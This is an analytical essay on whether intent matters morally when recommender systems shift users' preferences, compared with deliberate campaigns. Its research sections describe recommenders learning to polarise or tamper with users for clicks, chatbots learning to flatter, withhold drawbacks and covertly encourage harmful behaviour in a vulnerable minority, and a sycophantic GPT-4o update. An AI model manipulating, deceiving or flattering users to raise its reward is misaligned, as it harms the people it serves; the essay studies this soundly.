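# Unintended Preference Change by Automated Systems and Deliberate Persuasion: Does Intent Make a Moral Difference?

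## Changing what people want, on purpose and by accident

What people want changes throughout their lives, often because of other people. Parents, friends, preachers and advertisers all influence what a person comes to like, some of them deliberately. Automated systems that pick which videos, posts and products a person sees can now change that person's tastes too, even if nobody at the company running them intended the change or knew about it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the lack of intent makes a moral difference, and if so, to what.

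The four cases that follow differ only in intention. In each, a hundred thousand people use the same video app. In January they would rather mend and keep the clothes they own than buy new ones. By December, after watching many videos of cheerful strangers unpacking parcels of clothes, they would rather buy new ones every few weeks. The videos, their order and their effect on each viewer are the same in all four cases.

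In the *planned campaign*, a clothing company hires a team to cause the change. The team chooses the videos, pays the strangers who appear in them, and hides its involvement because viewers who knew about it would be wary.

The *unnoticed feed* has no such team. The app's owner has trained its recommender, the system that selects and ranks what each user sees, to get clicks. Parcel videos get clicks, and people who have come to care about new clothes click on more of these videos. Nobody planned or has noticed this change in taste.

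The *known feed* starts out the same way. Then the company's researchers find and measure the change, and the managers read their report. The managers don't want to change anyone's taste in clothes, but they leave the system running because clicks are up.

In the *delegated campaign*, a clothing company gives its advertising budget to an optimiser and tells it to maximise sales. An optimiser is anything that selects actions or settings because they score well on a measure. Here it is a program that tries thousands of combinations of video, audience and hour, and keeps the ones that are followed by purchases. Those turn out to be the ones that change people's taste, but the company only watches the sales figures and never asks how the program achieves them.

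*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes people who use AI to help them manipulate others, as in a disinformation campaign, from AI systems that behave manipulatively without any explicit human intent. The two feeds fall into the second category. The delegated campaign fits neither category well, because a person wants something from the users and a program works out how to get it.

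### Preferences, and what a recommender does with them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation, such as someone preferring X to Y. An evaluation differs from a belief about facts, since a person can know what a coat costs without wanting it. It is subjective because it belongs to someone, so "I prefer new clothes" doesn't mean that new clothes are better. It is comparative because it ranks one thing against another. Logicians write A ≻ B for "A is preferred to B", and they treat it as part of the meaning that nobody holds both A ≻ B and B ≻ A. A user who has gone from *mend* ≻ *buy* to *buy* ≻ *mend* has therefore reversed an old preference, not just added a new one.

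Preferences are also different from choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by what people choose, without reference to their minds, but most economists have not followed him. The difference matters for recommenders because their data consist mostly of choices, such as clicks. A click is a single act, and people click out of boredom, by mistake, or because a picture misled them.

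Choices can also change while the underlying taste stays the same. Someone who wants to keep warm may order wood, then order bricks instead when she decides to build a shelter. New information can have the same effect. A user who learns that her old coat is no longer waterproof may buy another because she still wants to stay dry. The users in the four cases, however, have the same facts and needs as in January but now rank the options in the opposite order. A person can check new information, but it is much less clear what it would mean to check a new taste.

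Most recommenders work by prediction. A video recommender, for example, uses a statistical model to estimate how likely a user is to click on each video, based on what she and similar users have clicked before. It puts the videos she is most likely to click at the top, records what she does, and uses the results to make the model's later estimates more accurate. Its score is based on engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks and watch time. Nothing in this procedure refers to what the user will want in the future. But her clicks become the data for the next round, so a change in what she wants can raise the score through a feedback loop that nobody designed to change her preferences.

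Carroll and colleagues give an example of how engagement can differ from interest. A recommender that maximises engagement may do best by drawing people into a long video series, which they finish without much enjoying it because they have already put hours into it (psychologists call this the sunk cost fallacy). They say the system has an *incentive* to do this, meaning that the behaviour would raise its reward in training. They add that a system with an incentive may never act on it, because it had too little data or training to find the behaviour. The unnoticed feed is therefore possible, but finding out whether it has happened on a given platform requires measurement, because knowing that the platform maximises clicks is not enough to tell.

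### Propaganda, advertising and marketing

The usual definitions of propaganda include intent. Jowett and O'Donnell (2015), in the standard textbook *Propaganda & Persuasion*, define it as the "deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior" to get a response that serves the propagandist's purpose. They explain "deliberate" as "willful, intentional, and premeditated". The word "attempt" also implies intent, since people can hardly attempt something by accident. Terence Qualter's 1962 definition, listed with other scholarly definitions in *What is Propaganda?*, also starts from a "deliberate attempt". The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, by contrast, counted nearly all biased messages as propaganda, even when the bias was unconscious.

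The textbook definition of propaganda does not require lying. During the Second World War, the film director John Ford filmed the battle of Midway for the US Navy and cut in scenes of an American family at home. When his editor asked whether this would be a propaganda film, Ford told him never to use that word in his presence again. Jowett and O'Donnell still classify it as propaganda. They grant that the film was neither deceitful nor false and that its source was known, but they count it because it shaped how viewers saw the war and did so to further its maker's purpose.

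In *Propaganda*, the American public relations adviser Edward Bernays (1928) defines propaganda as "a consistent, enduring effort to create or shape events" to influence how the public relates to an enterprise, an idea or a group. He illustrates this with a plan for selling pianos. The old-fashioned salesman tells people to buy a piano, while the modern one tries to make music rooms fashionable. He puts on an exhibition of period music rooms by well-known decorators, hung with rare tapestries. He then holds a ceremony there and invites a famous violinist, a popular artist and a society leader, whose presence gets the idea into the newspapers. Meanwhile, he persuades influential architects to include music rooms in their plans, perhaps with a niche for the piano, and lesser architects copy them. A householder with a music room then naturally thinks of buying a piano, and Bernays writes that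 this "will come to him as his own idea."

Bernays's piano plan differs from the planned campaign only in its technology. It is weak evidence that such campaigns succeed, because Bernays sold this kind of service and the plan is a sketch of what one might do, without sales figures. But he describes the aim very clearly. Elsewhere in the book, he says that metal furniture makers who try to win buyers over from wood are seeking to change the taste of a whole generation.

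Whether marketing involves an intent to change people depends on the definition. The American Marketing Association's *What Is Marketing?* defines it as the activity and institutions for creating, communicating, delivering and exchanging things of value, which includes no aim of changing anyone. The same page says that firms often use outbound marketing, where the seller makes the first contact, to influence preference for a brand. Definitions of advertising state the intent more directly. Dahlen and Rosengren (2016), in *If Advertising Won't Die, What Will it Be?*, surveyed academics and professionals and settled on "brand-initiated communication intent on impacting people". *Advertising as Persuasion*, a chapter in a university textbook, describes messages intended to make people aware of a product, get them to buy it, and eventually have them recommend it to others.

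By the textbook standard, the planned campaign is propaganda and neither feed is. The delegated campaign is advertising, since the company means to sell clothes, but it is doubtful that anyone there planned to change people's tastes. This settles only how to use the word "propaganda", not whether the users of the unnoticed feed have any less reason to complain.

### Intent and its neighbours

There are several states of mind between doing something on purpose and doing it by blameless accident, and criminal lawyers have the most exact vocabulary for them. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for the criminal statutes of American states, distinguishes acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. None of the four cases need involve a crime, but the same distinctions apply to them.

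Take a trumpeter who lives above a neighbour. If he plays at midnight in order to wake her, he *intends* to wake her, even if her lost sleep is only a means to something else, such as getting her to move out. If he plays at midnight because he has an audition in the morning, and is practically certain that the noise will wake her, then waking her is a *foreseen side effect*. He expects it, but it is neither his goal nor a means to it, and his practice would go just as well if she were deaf. He is *reckless* if he knows there is a serious chance that she is asleep, has no good reason to play at that hour, and plays anyway. He is *negligent* if he never thinks of her, although he hears her radio through the floor every evening and should have realised that she can hear him too.

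Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, a set of teaching notes on the Model Penal Code, ranks the four states of mind from purpose, the most culpable, down to negligence. Under the Code, when a criminal law doesn't specify the state of mind it requires, recklessness is enough for guilt but negligence is not, so the person must have been aware of the risk.

The planned campaign is clearly a case of intent. In the known feed, the change is a foreseen side effect if the researchers' report leaves no real doubt about it. If the report describes only a serious risk, and the managers have no good reason to take that risk, they are reckless. In the unnoticed feed, the company is at most negligent, and only if it could reasonably have expected the change and should have looked for it.

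The delegated campaign is the hard case to classify. The company intends sales, and the optimiser achieves them by changing people's tastes, but nobody at the company chose that method or knows about it. Much depends on what they suspect. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it does not. A company with a fair idea that its optimiser was changing tastes would have a poor defence in saying that it never asked.

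Calling an effect "merely foreseen" does not excuse it either. The phrase comes from the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* stresses that the good must be in proportion to the harm, and that plausible versions also require people to minimize the harm. A doctor who treats kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine is not excused because he only wanted to relieve the pain. The managers of the known feed would likewise have to show what good the extra clicks do and that they had looked for a less harmful setting.

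### Four questions in one

"Does intent matter?" sounds like a single question, but at least four are tangled up in it.

One question is whether the influence counts as *manipulation*. The word usually refers to influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, such as guilt trips, nagging, or making someone doubt her own judgement, but its exact definition is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposed definitions into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing a person's reason, as trickery, or as pressure. It also describes an algorithm very like the one in the delegated campaign, which tries out content and notifications and keeps whatever raises purchases or engagement. Such an algorithm could settle on influences that people would call manipulation if a human had picked them, and philosophers have not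 agreed on what to call them when no human did.

Another question is whether the influence is *wrong*. An interrogator who plays on a captured terrorist's feelings to learn where a bomb is has manipulated her, but most people would think he was justified. Bernays also separated these questions. He thought that whether propaganda was good or bad depended on the merit of its cause and the correctness of its information. But what someone counts as manipulation limits what they can say about whether it is wrong. If they count all influence except rational persuasion and coercion as manipulation, and also hold that manipulation is always wrong, they must condemn every appeal to feeling.

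Whether a person is *harmed*, or left less *autonomous* (less in charge of her own choices), is also a separate question from whether the act was wrong. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend uses a manipulative trick to keep her from going. She is better off, and the trick supports a decision she made for herself, but many people would still think it better if the friend had found an honest way to do it. In the four cases, the users' tastes change by the same amount and through the same videos, so anyone who thinks the planned campaign leaves them worse off than the unnoticed feed has to explain where the extra harm comes from.

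The last question is who is to *blame*, and how much. This is separate from the question about manipulation, though the two are easy to confuse. Young children manipulate their parents, but nobody blames them as they would an adult. With the feeds, by contrast, there may be much to complain about but nobody who had the state of mind that blame normally requires.

A person can consistently answer these questions differently, for instance by holding that intent matters greatly to blame but not at all to what the users have lost. Still, much of the disagreement about automated influence falls into three camps. Definitions collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrate each one. The first camp holds that *intent is essential*, so influence is manipulative, and wrong in the way that manipulation is wrong, only if somebody means it to be. Massimo Renzo, for example, defines manipulation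 as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. The second holds that *only the influence matters*, so the moral assessment depends on what the influence does to a person and how, whoever or whatever exerts it. Anne Barnhill's definition, for example, requires that a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal in ways typically not in her interest, but not that anyone intend this. The third, which Michael Klenk defends, holds that *indifference is enough*, so influence can be manipulative even if nobody wants to lead anyone astray, as long as the influencer uses whatever works and does not care whether it gives people a reason to do what they end up doing.

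## How a recommender changes preferences nobody set out to change

The users of the unnoticed feed came to want new clothes every few weeks, though nobody at the company had planned it. A feedback loop can produce such a change. The recommender shows a user a handful of the thousands of available videos, and she may watch one. Watching it changes her taste slightly, perhaps because she gets used to that kind of video or sees people enjoying something she had never considered. Her later clicks reflect the new taste, and the company retrains the recommender on records of those clicks. The new version shows a slightly different handful, and the cycle starts again.

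The company's records don't show the change in taste separately. If a user clicks on more parcel videos in March than in January, the system may have become better at predicting what she already liked, or she may have come to like the videos by watching them. Retraining works the same way in both cases, so engineers who see the click rate rising can easily mistake a change in the user for an improvement in the system's predictions.

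*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term in its title for a change in the distribution of a system's data caused by the system's own outputs. For a recommender, that distribution is the pattern of who turns up and what they click on. A crash-prediction program trained on summer driving gets unfamiliar data when it snows, but the program didn't cause that change. A recommender can shift its own data by driving some kinds of user away or by changing what the remaining users like. Standard training methods assume that neither happens, because they treat every data point as a fresh draw from a fixed distribution.

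Such a shift is not necessarily bad. A collision alarm also changes its own data, because it makes drivers brake and so reduces collisions, as intended.

### Thirty rounds with two topics

Suppose an app shows a user one video in each of 30 rounds, either about mending clothes (topic A) or about unpacking parcels of new clothes (topic B). At first she clicks on a topic A video with probability 0.55, and each one she is shown raises that probability by 0.01. Her probability of clicking on a topic B video starts at 0.45, but each one she is shown raises it by 0.03, up to a maximum of 0.90.

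A *myopic* system picks whichever topic is likelier to get a click in the current round. It picks A in round 1, and because showing A makes her likelier to click on A, it picks A in every later round too. The expected number of clicks is 30 × 0.55, plus 0.01 × (0 + 1 + … + 29) for the gradual rise, or 16.5 + 4.35 = 20.85.

A *long-horizon* system picks the sequence with the most expected clicks over all 30 rounds, which is to show B every time. Over the first 15 rounds, the probability of a click rises from 0.45 to 0.87, giving 9.9 expected clicks. The probability is 0.90 in each of the remaining 15 rounds, which adds 13.5 expected clicks for a total of 23.4.

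| Rounds played | Expected clicks so far, always A | Expected clicks so far, always B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 2.85 | 2.55 |
| 10 | 5.95 | 5.85 |
| 11 | 6.60 | 6.60 |
| 20 | 12.90 | 14.40 |
| 30 | 20.85 | 23.40 |

The early showings of B work like an investment. They cost clicks at first, and they pay off only because they change the user.

After the myopic system has shown her A 30 times, she clicks on A with probability 0.85 and still clicks on B with probability 0.45, so her mild leaning toward A has become a strong one. After the long-horizon system has shown her B 30 times, she clicks on B with probability 0.90 and still clicks on A with probability 0.55. If her clicks are a fair guide to her tastes, the long-horizon system has reversed her preference. Neither system had any instructions about her tastes. Both were scored on clicks, and they differed only in how many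 rounds ahead they counted.

A myopic system can also reverse her preference by accident. If a glitch shows her B four times at the start, her probability of clicking on B rises to 0.57, above A's 0.55, and the myopic system then shows her B in every later round. By round 30 she likes parcels as much as she would have under the long-horizon system, so someone who looked only at her final taste could not tell which system she had been using.

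### Incentives that are present, hidden, revealed or pursued

Krueger and colleagues use four terms to separate these cases. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the system's score. It is *hidden* if the system learns as if the incentive were absent. It is *revealed* if the system, given enough capacity and experience, would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, and *pursued* if the system behaves that way.

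In the example, both systems have an incentive to build up a taste for parcels, because B brings in more clicks over 30 rounds. The incentive is hidden from the myopic system, which counts only the next click. It is revealed to the long-horizon system, but that system will act on it only if it learns to do so in training.

A longer horizon gives a system more room to influence users. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a recommender cannot get someone addicted in a single step, but a capable one that optimises over many steps could. A designer who wants to leave users' tastes alone might therefore choose a myopic system, expecting the incentive to change those tastes to stay hidden. Krueger and colleagues asked whether it stays hidden when engineers change the training method but not the score.

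### A guessing game with a loophole

Their first test is a guessing game. In each round the system guesses two numbers, and its penalty is the squared error. Both numbers come from bell curves centred on zero, so the best guess for each in any single round is zero. But if the system guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected penalty now but makes the next round easier, which is the same trade as showing topic B. The system passes if it keeps guessing zero.

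Ordinary training passed the test. It adjusted the guesses after each round only to reduce that round's error, so a bad guess got no credit for the easy target that followed.

The researchers then added an outer loop, a second process that compares whole learners and decides which ones to keep. They used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Now the systems often failed. A learner that happened to guess high had easier targets, so its error was low when the outer loop compared the learners, and the outer loop copied it. Failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain such a learner, and with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

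The second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the system plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. A system that counts only the current round should always defect, and the ordinary learners did. With the outer loop added, many learned to cooperate. One common method, Q-learning, failed the test by cooperating in 10 of 30 runs even without an outer loop, though only from a contrived starting point. It mostly repeated its last move, so its cooperative moves tended to coincide with rewards from earlier cooperation.

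These games are deliberately so simple that a learner that can find the incentive will almost certainly act on it. They are good for detecting whether a training method reveals an incentive, but they don't measure how often this happens in real products, where the reward for changing users may be small or hard to find.

### The simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. In each round a user visits, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on an article according to her interests. Her type then becomes more loyal to the site in proportion to its interest in the top article, so users who get good recommendations visit more often. Her type also becomes slightly more interested in the top article's topic. The researchers based this change in interests on experiments in which people who had already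 seen a false news story were more likely to believe it.

The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. The researchers ran it with and without the outer loop, in 20 matched trials. With the outer loop, its predictions became accurate sooner, the users' interests moved faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred rounds the site typically had only one type of user left.

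A system that learns faster might cause more drift simply because it is more accurate, so the researchers also compared systems with equal accuracy. Systems with the outer loop had changed their users more when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. This suggests that, among the more accurate systems, the outer loop favoured those that made their users easier to predict. The pattern appeared only in settings where loyalty changed faster than interests.

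The researchers wrote preference change into the simulation's rules, so that every showing of a topic raised the user's interest in it, with or without the outer loop. The simulation therefore cannot show that recommenders change people. The researchers acknowledge this, and claim only that an outer loop can make the drift faster or larger. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reused the set-up and got a similar result. By default, the system gradually drew in predictable users and made their tastes even more predictable.

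### User tampering

The outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' feed selected recommenders that happened to change their users. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that could directly learn to change its users. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and learns which ones lead to the highest total reward. The recommender earned one point per click over a session of 30 political articles, and for each article it could choose a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source.

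The simulated users differed in how likely they were to click on each source. A strongly left-wing user, for instance, started with a probability of 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for the other two. To model polarisation, whenever a partisan user saw an article from the opposing side, her probability of clicking on her own side's articles tended to rise, up to a maximum of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on field research which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more partisan.

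The system learned a three-phase strategy. During roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, and their clicks revealed which side they were on. In the second quarter, it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more than before. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with left and right swapped.

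This gains more clicks than it loses. Each right-wing article shown to the strongly left-wing user reduces expected clicks by 0.3, so showing them for a quarter of a session loses a little over two clicks. If her probability of clicking on left-wing articles rises from 0.4 to the maximum, the last 15 articles bring in 5.25 extra clicks.

Two details suggest that the system was responding to its influence on users rather than showing opposing articles at random. It left centrist users alone, since the polarisation rule did not apply to them. It also used the same three phases on new users who were not part of its training.

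Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. By this definition, the long-horizon system in the two-topic example exploits tampering, because it would have shown A if it had been trained in a world where tastes were fixed. The myopic system also changes the user, but it doesn't exploit tampering, because it shows A in both worlds. The definition leaves open whether a system that meets it is aiming at the change.

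A crude alternative collected about as much reward as the system did, without polarising anyone. It recommended sources at random for ten rounds and then stuck with whichever had earned the most clicks. Yet whenever the researchers retrained their system, it learned the polarising strategy again. A company in this position could have avoided the harm while losing few clicks, but only if somebody had compared the two strategies on something other than clicks.

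The authors acknowledge that their simulation is limited. It has only three sources and a single rule for polarisation, which makes it much simpler than a real platform, and it uses a basic form of Q-learning, where industry uses versions built on large neural networks. They conclude that such a system can learn to tamper with users, but leave open what it would do with real ones.

### Later simulations

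Later simulations drop some of these simplifications. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) borrowed a model from economics in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be easy to satisfy. A long-horizon recommender scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for a myopic one. The long-horizon recommender pushed its users' preferences into one narrow region, and the myopic one pushed them the same way but less strongly.

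The researchers also scored users' eventual choices by the preferences those users had started with. The choices scored 1.99 under the myopic system and −0.08 under the long-horizon one, so the system with the higher engagement provided no net value by its users' original preferences. But again, the researchers had chosen a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive.

In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from real purchase records from Amazon and listening records from the music service Last.fm, then simulated two years of use with eight kinds of recommender, retrained monthly. The variety in what each person consumed shrank steadily in both datasets. It shrank at a similar pace however often the simulated users followed recommendations, which makes it hard to attribute the decline to the recommenders. When these users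 chose for themselves, 40% of the options they considered were their own past favourites, so the model also builds narrowing into the users' own choices. The model tracks only what people consume, not what they prefer.

In all these simulations, the users never notice that their preferences are changing. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who notice when their opinions shift. Whenever such a user finds that her opinion has moved too far from where it began, she becomes less likely to click. If the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from her starting point, she eventually stops clicking altogether, and the recommender can then influence her only through her friends. This limits the feedback loop, but only if she remembers what she used to think and wants to keep thinking it. Someone whose taste in clothes has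 changed over eleven months may not remember her old taste, or may be happy with the new one.

No simulation can settle how far real feeds move real users, since each one assumes some answer to that question.

### A company as an outer loop

Perhaps few companies use population-based training on their feeds, but ordinary product development, which includes retraining models, can have the same structure. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper on reinforcement learning, describes a setting called performative prediction, in which people change in response to a model that makes predictions about them. An obvious response is to keep retraining the model on the latest data. This can work well in idealised cases, but according to the paper, repeating a procedure designed for a static world can lead to complex and unwieldy behaviour.

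Retraining alone only keeps up with users as they change, but product testing also selects between versions of the recommender. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to one random group of users and the old version to another, and after a while it keeps the version with better results. Suppose the old version shows topic A and the new one, because of some unrelated tweak, shows topic B. If the test lasts 10 rounds, the old version wins narrowly, by 5.95 clicks to 5.85. If it lasts 30 rounds, the new version wins by 23.4 to 20.85, and the company gives it to everyone.

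Both versions may be entirely myopic, but the test compares them over a longer period, and the length of that period determines which version is kept. The managers see only that people click more on the new version. By keeping it, they have selected it for changing people's tastes, even though nobody there thought about tastes.

This selection is much weaker than in the simulations, where the outer loop compared up to a thousand learners at a time. A company tests far fewer versions, learns little from each test beyond whether to keep that version, and has people try the product first. The company decides how much weight to give those people's doubts when a version's numbers are good.

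### Chatbots trained on approval

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

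When OpenAI then tested the update, its automated evaluations looked good, and an A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. It finished the release on Friday 25 April and began restoring the old version the following Monday.

Accounts differ on how much OpenAI knew. The company wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic, but managers released it anyway because users of that version came back more often. The episode resembles the unnoticed feed on OpenAI's account but is closer to the known feed on the newspaper's.

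In this episode, users' approval changed the chatbot, but OpenAI's account gives no measurement of whether the chatbot changed what users wanted. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already simulated both effects. They repeatedly retrained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In one setting, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If she tries it, she enjoys it and rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of the simulated users went ahead. The researchers concede that this setting is unrealistic.

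Another of their findings depends less on such assumptions. When only 2% of users gave good ratings for encouraging harmful behaviour, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and encouraged them while giving everyone else normal advice. A company that looked only at averages across users could easily miss this.

Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw sycophancy as an industry-wide problem with no easy fix. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would start giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people enjoy at first but later regret. But it also means judging the system over a longer period, in which it can raise its score by changing what satisfies people, as the system that showed topic B did.

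## The view that intent is what makes the influence wrong

People who hold that intent is essential can accept that the planned campaign and the unnoticed feed leave people with exactly the same tastes. They think the campaign's viewers still have a complaint that the feed's users lack, because somebody set out to change the viewers' tastes and hid the attempt.

### Definitions that require intent

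*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. An influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. The weaknesses include biases, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind, and fears and wishes that an advertiser can attach to a product.

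They also require that someone intends the influence to be hidden. People know that moods, habits and surroundings affect them in ways they don't notice, and they still regard their decisions as their own, but they don't expect another person to be secretly arranging those surroundings. Smokers who see graphic health warnings on cigarette packs, for example, can roughly work out that health officials want them to stop and are using fear and disgust as well as information. If it came out that the alcohol industry had bribed the officials, hoping that smokers would turn to drink, the public would reasonably feel manipulated, even though the pictures would be as accurate as before and would work in the same way.

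The planned campaign is manipulation by this definition because the team hides its part in the videos. The users of the unnoticed feed also don't know what is changing them, but nobody has hidden it from them.

In an account he first published in 1996, Robert Noggle argues that someone manipulates a person if he intentionally moves her beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals as he himself understands them. The ideals are that her beliefs are true and relevant, her desires fit what she believes she has reason to do, and her emotions suit the situation. Noggle chose the manipulator's own standards partly because he doubted that there is an objective standard for whether, say, hope or worry suits a situation. Lying similarly depends on the speaker's own view, since a liar asserts what he believes to be false.

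A recommender with no view of what its users ought to want cannot manipulate them in this sense. But some deliberate campaigners also seem not to count as manipulators. Suppose the clothing company's team sincerely believes that people are better off buying new clothes every few weeks. The team isn't trying to lead anyone astray about clothes, but its secrecy still counts against it. It hides its involvement because it expects viewers who knew to be wary, so it is probably withholding something it regards as relevant to their choice.

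Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, raises the problem of sincere manipulators. He imagines a racist school principal who talks down to a student from an oppressed group in order to frighten her. The principal sincerely thinks she ought to feel afraid, so on Noggle's 1996 account he probably isn't manipulating her. Werner also imagines Egon, who believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state whenever they serve his interests. On the same account, Egon can never manipulate anybody. A company convinced that customers ought to want whatever it sells would be in the same position. These cases are a good reason not to judge manipulation by the manipulator's own standards, but a philosopher could still require intent and measure the victim's mistakes by an objective standard.

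Noggle later simplified the account. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), he describes manipulation as an attempt to get someone to make a mistake, and his 2025 book develops this into the Mistake Account. The mistake may be a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or it may be an *akratic* choice, one that a person makes against her own better judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 2025 version holds that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. This gives the intent view only limited support, because if the new taste for clothes is a mistake, the users of the unnoticed feed are just as mistaken as the viewers of the campaign. Intent would then determine only whether the influence counts as manipulation, and its moral weight would have to come from something else.

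### Using viewers as a means

Massimo Renzo (2025) tries to explain that weight with Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. The principle permits a shopper to use a baker as a means of getting bread, because the baker knows what is going on and has agreed to it. Renzo thinks that a manipulator does something distinctive by turning his victim's ability to act for reasons against itself and making it serve his ends. A drug or a hypnotist might bypass her reasoning altogether, but a manipulator needs it to carry out his plan.

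Applied to the planned campaign, the argument goes like this:

1. It is wrong to make a person's own reasoning serve one's ends while keeping her from judging whether to go along.
2. The campaign's team does this. Its plan needs viewers to see the strangers' pleasure as a reason to buy, and it hides from them that a clothing company paid for the performance.
3. Using something as a means requires having an end and a plan in which the thing plays a part.
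4. Nobody behind the unnoticed feed has a plan in which viewers come to want different clothes.
5. So the campaign wrongs its viewers in a way that the unnoticed feed does not.

The fourth premise needs some care, because the app's owner does use its users, showing them videos to earn money from their clicks. A defender of the premise can reply that users roughly understand this arrangement and that it doesn't depend on their changing their minds about anything. This reply seems right for users who think of the feed as entertainment paid for by advertising, but it is less convincing for those who believe the app picks what is good for them.

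Renzo also has to explain what is wrong with manipulation that serves its victim, such as a friend's trick that keeps a woman from returning to an abusive partner. The friend seems to be promoting her ends and not his own. Renzo answers that the friend has made it *his* end that she achieve her goal, and has imposed this on her instead of leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. If this is correct, the planned campaign would wrong its viewers even if they ended up happier. An unwelcome implication is that the friend also does something wrong, though the woman's safety may well outweigh it.

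Other philosophers doubt that manipulation is inherently wrong. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that no wrong-making feature, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. In his 2025 book, he counts many ordinary kindnesses as manipulation, including using non-rational influence to calm an insecure person and make a conversation go more smoothly. A host who does this intends to change how a guest feels, and few guests would object if they found out. So intent alone can't make an influence wrong. The planned campaign meets the first premise because the team also hides a fact that viewers would want to consider.

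Cass Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) points out that welfarists, who judge acts by how well people's lives go, can object to manipulation as well as Kantians can. The manipulator's choice replaces that of the person affected, who probably knows more about their own life. But this objection doesn't depend much on intent, because a recommender that learns only from clicks also has very little information about whether its users can afford new clothes.

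### Harm as a means and as a side effect

Suppose the change of taste harms the viewers, perhaps because they spend money they had been saving. The doctrine of double effect then treats the planned campaign differently from the known feed. The campaign's team needs the change of taste as a means, since without it the viewers would go on mending their clothes. The managers of the known feed expect the change only as a side effect, and would be just as pleased with clicks from people who went on mending. If the doctrine is true, the team needs a stronger justification than the managers do for causing the same harm.

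The team could reply that it doesn't intend any *harm*. It wants people to buy clothes, and would be glad if they could do so without getting poorer. The same problem arises in a case philosophers discuss about two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, while a strategic bomber destroys a weapons factory knowing that the same number of civilians nearby will die. Many people judge the terror bomber more harshly, but he could say that he doesn't strictly need the civilians to be dead. He only needs the enemy to believe, until the war is over, that they are dead.

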